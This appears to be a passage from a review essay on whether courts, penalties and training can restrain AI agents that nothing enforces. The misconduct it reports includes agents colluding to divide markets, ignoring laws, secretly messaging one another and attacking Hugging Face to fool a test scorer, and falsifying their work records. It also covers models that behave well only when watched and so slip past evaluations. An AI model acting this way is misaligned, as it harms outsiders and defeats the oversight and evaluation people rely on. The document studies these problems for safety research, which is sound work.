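Even a court with loyal officers needs judges who can tell what the parties have done. Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar minds. Judicial review, for instance, works only if judges can assess whether someone has exceeded their authority.

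He distinguishes reasoning that is hidden from reasoning that humans could not follow even if they saw all of it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court let judges consult a program that estimated whether a defendant would reoffend, although its maker kept the method secret. The method was a fairly simple statistical model that a judge could have understood if the company had disclosed it. The court also required warnings about the program's limits and left the decision to the judge. With a much stronger AI system, disclosure might not help, and the judge might have no independent opinion to weigh against the system's advice.

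Rost also explains why adding human supervisors might not solve the problem. A central bank may explain its decisions poorly, but legislators can still question its officials and replace them, so the other checks still work when one is weak. With a far more capable AI system, all these checks would fail together because each relies on humans being able to judge the system's performance. Appeals would fail for the same reason. A higher court with better-qualified judges can correct a lower court's mistake, but neither court could recognise a mistake that no human could understand.

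Rost mainly considers a single AI authority that governs humans, but notes that several systems with different aims might change the analysis. In a lawsuit between two AI systems, each would have a reason to expose the other's false claims. If one party could point to the exact step where the other had cheated, a human judge would not need to work out a complicated answer alone.

Yudkowsky and Soares object to plans of this kind in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* AI systems might cooperate against the humans relying on their rivalry, and they can already exchange messages that humans fail to notice. Humans who caught a system cheating would also have to know what to do about it. The danger of collusion seems smaller in a real dispute than in an exercise humans have arranged, since each party wants to win. But both parties might prefer to settle secretly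 and use the trial to persuade the judge of something that benefits them at human expense.

Law might also become too complicated for human judges. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if AI systems drafted and interpreted most of it, people could find the legal system increasingly alien. Politicians might formally make the decisions while asking AI systems what the law was.

### Restraint without a court

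Humans might avoid the worst outcome even if they lost every court. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson models a misaligned AI system that cares nothing for humans. It wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which it can either buy or steal from the humans who own it. Thompson then weakens the humans' position step by step.

| The humans' situation | What restrains the AI system | What it does |
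|---|---|---|
| They can afford to punish theft | Fines, or limits on its electricity and computing | Buys the zinc |
| They cannot punish it but can move to a rival's territory | Losing future zinc to the rival | Takes part of the zinc each period |
| They cannot punish it or leave | Humans would produce less after losing everything | Takes part of the zinc each period, like a tax |
| It has only one opportunity to take zinc | Humans produce only what they need for themselves | Pays in advance for more |

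Something like a court or a government enforces the rules only in the first situation. In the others, the AI system holds back because taking everything would leave it with less zinc later.

In the third situation, let S be what it gains in the first period by stealing everything, s what it can steal in each later period, and T what it collects per period by taxing. It values each period at a fraction d of the one before. Taxing forever is worth T ÷ (1 − d), and stealing is worth S + ds ÷ (1 − d), so the system prefers to tax if

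d ≥ (S − T) ÷ (S − s)

Suppose S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10. The system taxes if it values each period at least two-thirds as much as the one before. Thompson expects AI systems to be patient because they can back themselves up and have no natural lifespan.

The fourth situation is based on Peter Leeson's research on traders and bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule. A thief cannot steal goods that do not exist yet, so people who expect robbery can refuse to produce a surplus until someone pays for it. The AI system pays if it would rather have zinc later than ignore the humans now. If ignoring them is worth 8 to it and the zinc would be worth 10 on delivery, it must value the later period at least 80% as much as the present one. A less patient system leaves the humans alone, and they have barely enough to live on.

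Thompson concludes that complete predation occurs only if humans can neither punish the AI system nor escape from it, and the system is impatient. But his model also assumes that human production remains worth having. He defends this assumption with comparative advantage, which Salib and Goldstein also use to suggest that an AI system might hire humans to free its chips for better uses.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes Yudkowsky's answer that comparative advantage did not save horses from the glue factory once there were cars. It also did not make trading with Native Americans more profitable for Europeans than taking their land, because the land could be worth more than its inhabitants' labour. In Thompson's terms, an AI system might earn more from the land each period without humans on it than it could collect from them in tax. If s were 60 and T still 40, stealing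 would bring in more in every period. Patience would then no longer protect humans, because even a perfectly patient system would take the land.

The restraint the model predicts can also be grim. Thompson accepts that the AI system might enslave humans, and argues that it would feed and educate them and give them medical care if this increased what it could extract. He calls this a protection against gratuitous cruelty, but it would not prevent cruelty that is useful to the system, just as American slaveholders whipped people to make them work harder. If an AI system needs nothing from humans but harms them by accident, such as through pollution, Thompson suggests that they could pay it to stop, though it is hard to see what they could offer it.

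Human judges might still be somewhat useful to a ruler of this kind. Thompson thinks that even an AI system without rivals might promise a fixed tax or a fair procedure before taking anything, so that humans would feel safe enough to produce more. A court could help make that promise believable by announcing publicly when the system had broken its own rules, so that humans could respond by producing less, much as the buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model boycott a seller. But such a court would judge disputes between an AI ruler and its human subjects, not disputes among AI systems.

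## How present AI agents treat rules that nothing enforces

The arguments about far stronger AI systems rest on models and historical comparisons because no such systems exist yet, but researchers can observe how today's AI agents behave when nothing enforces a rule. Most of these agents are large language models, systems trained on huge amounts of text, that users have set up to take actions as well as answer questions. There is little direct evidence, and nearly all of it dates from 2025 and 2026.

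### A ban with and without penalties

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a declared rule with an enforced one. Two agents each ran an imaginary firm that made the same two products. In every round, the agents chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. Each agent's instructions were to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The agents could not talk to each other, but they could see past prices, profits and market shares. In earlier research, agents in this position had learned to divide the market, with each firm concentrating on a different product.

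The researchers ran the game 90 times under each of three regimes. The first had no rule. In the second, the prompt banned collusion and market division and warned that someone might be monitoring, but nothing happened to an agent that broke the ban. In the third, a program looked for signs of market division and responded with warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profits, and finally suspension from the market. The researchers scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe) by how far the firms had divided the market beyond what theory predicts for independent competitors.

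| | No rule | Ban only | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The ban alone had little effect. Severe collusion appeared in 45 runs without a rule and 40 with the ban, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Under the ban, GPT-5 Mini's average score rose from 2.93 to 3.60, while Grok-4 Fast's fell from 3.20 to 2.40. Penalties lowered the average score in all six combinations of models tested. If penalties made no difference, all six averages would move in the same direction only about once in 32 tries.

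Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the result with an inequality much like Vanberg's. Collusion stops paying when

p × S ≥ D

Here p is the chance that evidence of collusion triggers a penalty, S is the size of the penalty, and D is the extra profit from colluding. If colluding earns an extra $400 a round and the chance of a penalty is one half, the penalty has to be at least $800. A ban with no penalty makes S zero, so an agent that cares only about profit will ignore the ban whenever colluding is more profitable.

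The penalties worked mostly by being imposed rather than by deterring violations in advance. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines, nearly five per run. The third regime also added more than penalties. Each agent received a notice every round with its own status, its rival's status and advice to diversify its production, which is the behaviour the score measured. The agents under the plain ban got no such advice. Sending the same notices without deducting any money would show how much of the improvement came from the fines.

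### A command that agents obeyed

In another experiment, most agents obeyed a rule with no penalty attached. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models each act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose a supplier of toner cartridges. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, while the cheapest with an environmental certificate charged $5,200 and took longer to deliver. When told that the law now required a certified supplier, with no mention of a fine, ten of the twelve models chose a certified supplier every time. The other two did so in 96% and 83% of trials.

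Adding a small fine made some models less obedient. The prompt now included a fine of $2,400 and described an audit as unlikely, so breaking the law was cheaper on average than obeying it. Compliance fell from 100% to 34% in Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% in Gemma 4. Five other models also complied less, but those declines were smaller and could be chance, since each test had only about 25 trials. The remaining five did not change. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of daycare centres in which parents collected their children late more often once there was a fine for it, seemingly because they treated the fine as a price. Tyler and Mentovich's warning that threats can weaken people's own commitment to rules may apply to some AI models too.

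The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. The purchasing assistant had no rival and could obey its clear command with a single choice. The firms' agents had to avoid a pattern that built up over many rounds, while repeatedly being prompted to maximise profit.

The purchasing assistants may also have been obeying the prompt more than the law. If they were following the law itself, the wording should not have mattered much. Yet when the prompt only reported that the state had enacted a regulation covering such purchases, compliance without a fine ranged from 19% to 100%. When a policy from the company's board put cost first, five models complied only 0% to 4% of the time, whatever the fine. When the user mentioned an urgent deadline, no model complied more than 9% of the time under the neutral wording and the small fine. After the researchers added an instruction to follow all laws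 regardless of what the user asked, only Qwen 3.5 Flash fully recovered, while the others complied 0% to 45% of the time.

In 96% of 6,743 violations, the agent mentioned the regulation but still recommended the uncertified supplier. This is closer to open defiance than to the evasion that human officials tend to prefer, perhaps because an AI purchasing assistant has no career to protect.

### Agents that have to punish one another

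A referee without force needs others to penalise whoever ignores a ruling, as the buyers do in Hadfield and Weingast's model. Present AI agents do not seem good at imposing such penalties.

The usual test is a public-goods game. Each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool, which grows and is then shared equally. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does better by keeping its own tokens. In human groups, contributions usually rise if players can pay to punish those who give too little. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), the option to punish lowered contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. Contributions collapsed furthest in the models that punished most. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that punishment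 did not increase cooperation at any model size tested. Whether an agent was punished in one round had almost no relation to whether it punished others in the next, so the agents were not retaliating.

More reasoning may not make agents more cooperative. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents chose each round between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, tended to free-ride. But greater ability did help in a 2024 study of a shared fishery, described in *PAVE* (2026). Weaker models overfished until the stock collapsed, while the most capable ones sustained it without enforcement.

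Agents that write their own rules are also reluctant to include sanctions. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups that deliberated about their rules tended to avoid punishing members, whereas an outside program that searched for the best rules chose punishment. One group adopted a minimum contribution with "automatic" deductions for anyone who fell short, but nothing in the simulation made the deductions, so each agent read the rule and decided for itself whether to comply. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), the simulation enforced each law that passed by turning it into working code. Five agents shared a fishery that could not always feed them all. They readily drafted laws to expel members but almost never passed them.

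These games had no referee to classify conduct as wrongful. A public verdict might make punishment by other agents more effective, as Hadfield and Weingast's theory predicts.

### Two incidents in July 2026

Agents have also ignored limits outside games. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a test of hacking skill with tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Errors in the test made some of the tasks impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to exchange messages and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

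According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. One agent judged the activity malicious and declined, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong.

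The agents did respond to enforcement they expected. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify cheats, so many of them looked for ways to falsify those records. They also developed working rules among themselves, with agreed words for stopping or vetoing an action on shared equipment. The rules sometimes failed and conflicts broke out, but no human had written the rules or judged disputes about them.

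The 700 agents all came from the small minority that had found the message board, so they are not a random sample. One unreleased model accounted for much of the activity, which makes their choices more like one decision repeated many times than 700 separate decisions. METR's investigators could not question that model, and had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

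The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found much less misconduct in its own evaluation that month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI found no unsanctioned actions in 112 runs (92%). The other ten runs contained 19 unsanctioned actions, which targeted real people or organisations on the internet and included attempts to deceive them. AISI found no evidence that these actions caused harm.

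Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. There were none in the 44 runs with other models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed to be told. The agents therefore broke no instruction, although GitHub, a site where programmers share code, confirmed that some of their actions violated its terms of service. AISI could not establish whether the agents knew that the people were real.

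### Training systems to obey the law

Some legal scholars want developers to build the missing restraint into the agents. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that AI agents in high-stakes work, especially government, should have "a strong motivation to obey the law" as one of their basic drives. Such an agent would be loyal to whoever it worked for but would refuse illegal orders. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan argue that governments should verify this before entrusting agents with public power. The proposal concerns future agents that could do any computer work as well as a human expert.

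O'Keefe and colleagues draw on a distinction from legal theory. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who cares about the law only because of what courts may do to him. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart contrasted this attitude with the "internal point of view" of people who treat a law as a reason to act. Tyler's research suggests that a sense of obligation gives many people a reason to obey even when punishment is unlikely.

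Training would try to produce the same effect by rewarding a model when it declines to break the law and correcting it when it does not. In terms of the inequality, it would add a weight m for illegality itself, so that an agent obeys when

p × S + m ≥ D

If m is larger than anything the agent could gain by breaking the law, the agent will obey even when p is zero. An agent with a large but limited m will obey in small matters but may disobey when enough is at stake, which is when a court would most need it to obey.

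Obeying the law also differs from obeying a court. Lincoln denied that he had broken the law when he disregarded Taney's opinion in *Merryman*. An agent sincerely motivated to follow the law might likewise decide that a judge had misread it. To support a referee, training would have to teach agents to accept a judgment they thought mistaken, at least until a higher court reversed it.

More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in August 2025 (Institute for Law & AI, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, 2026). *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines its legal basis and the technical obstacles to it. One serious obstacle is that developers can reward only the behaviour they observe. An agent that always obeys and an agent that obeys only when it might be caught will behave identically whenever both think someone is watching.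 Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite experiments in which models behaved well under evaluation while keeping aims they would pursue elsewhere, and others in which deceptive behaviour survived safety training.

Secret tests help only if the agent mistakes them for real opportunities. If an agent that would disobey whenever it was safe to is fooled by 5% of tests, a hundred independent tests have a more than 99% chance of exposing it. If a more perceptive agent is fooled by only 0.1%, that chance falls below 10%. Passing therefore becomes weaker evidence of obedience as agents get better at recognising tests.

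### What nobody has asked an agent to do

In all this evidence, the institutions around the agents were stronger than the agents. AISI stopped every run within an hour of discovering the incident, and Hugging Face cut off its attackers. An agent that obeys under these conditions may do so because of its training or because disobedience would fail, and one that disobeys may never have considered the consequences. *PAVE* notes that none of the earlier studies it reviews withdrew enforcement partway through to see how compliance changed.

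None of these agents had to accept a court's ruling against its own interest. The purchasing assistant was spending a company's money, and the agents in the games were playing for points they could not keep. A closer test would give two agents a dispute that mattered to their goals, have a human with no power to enforce the ruling announce publicly which should yield, and vary whether the loser believed it could safely refuse. McAdams and Nadler's experiments with students would be an obvious model.
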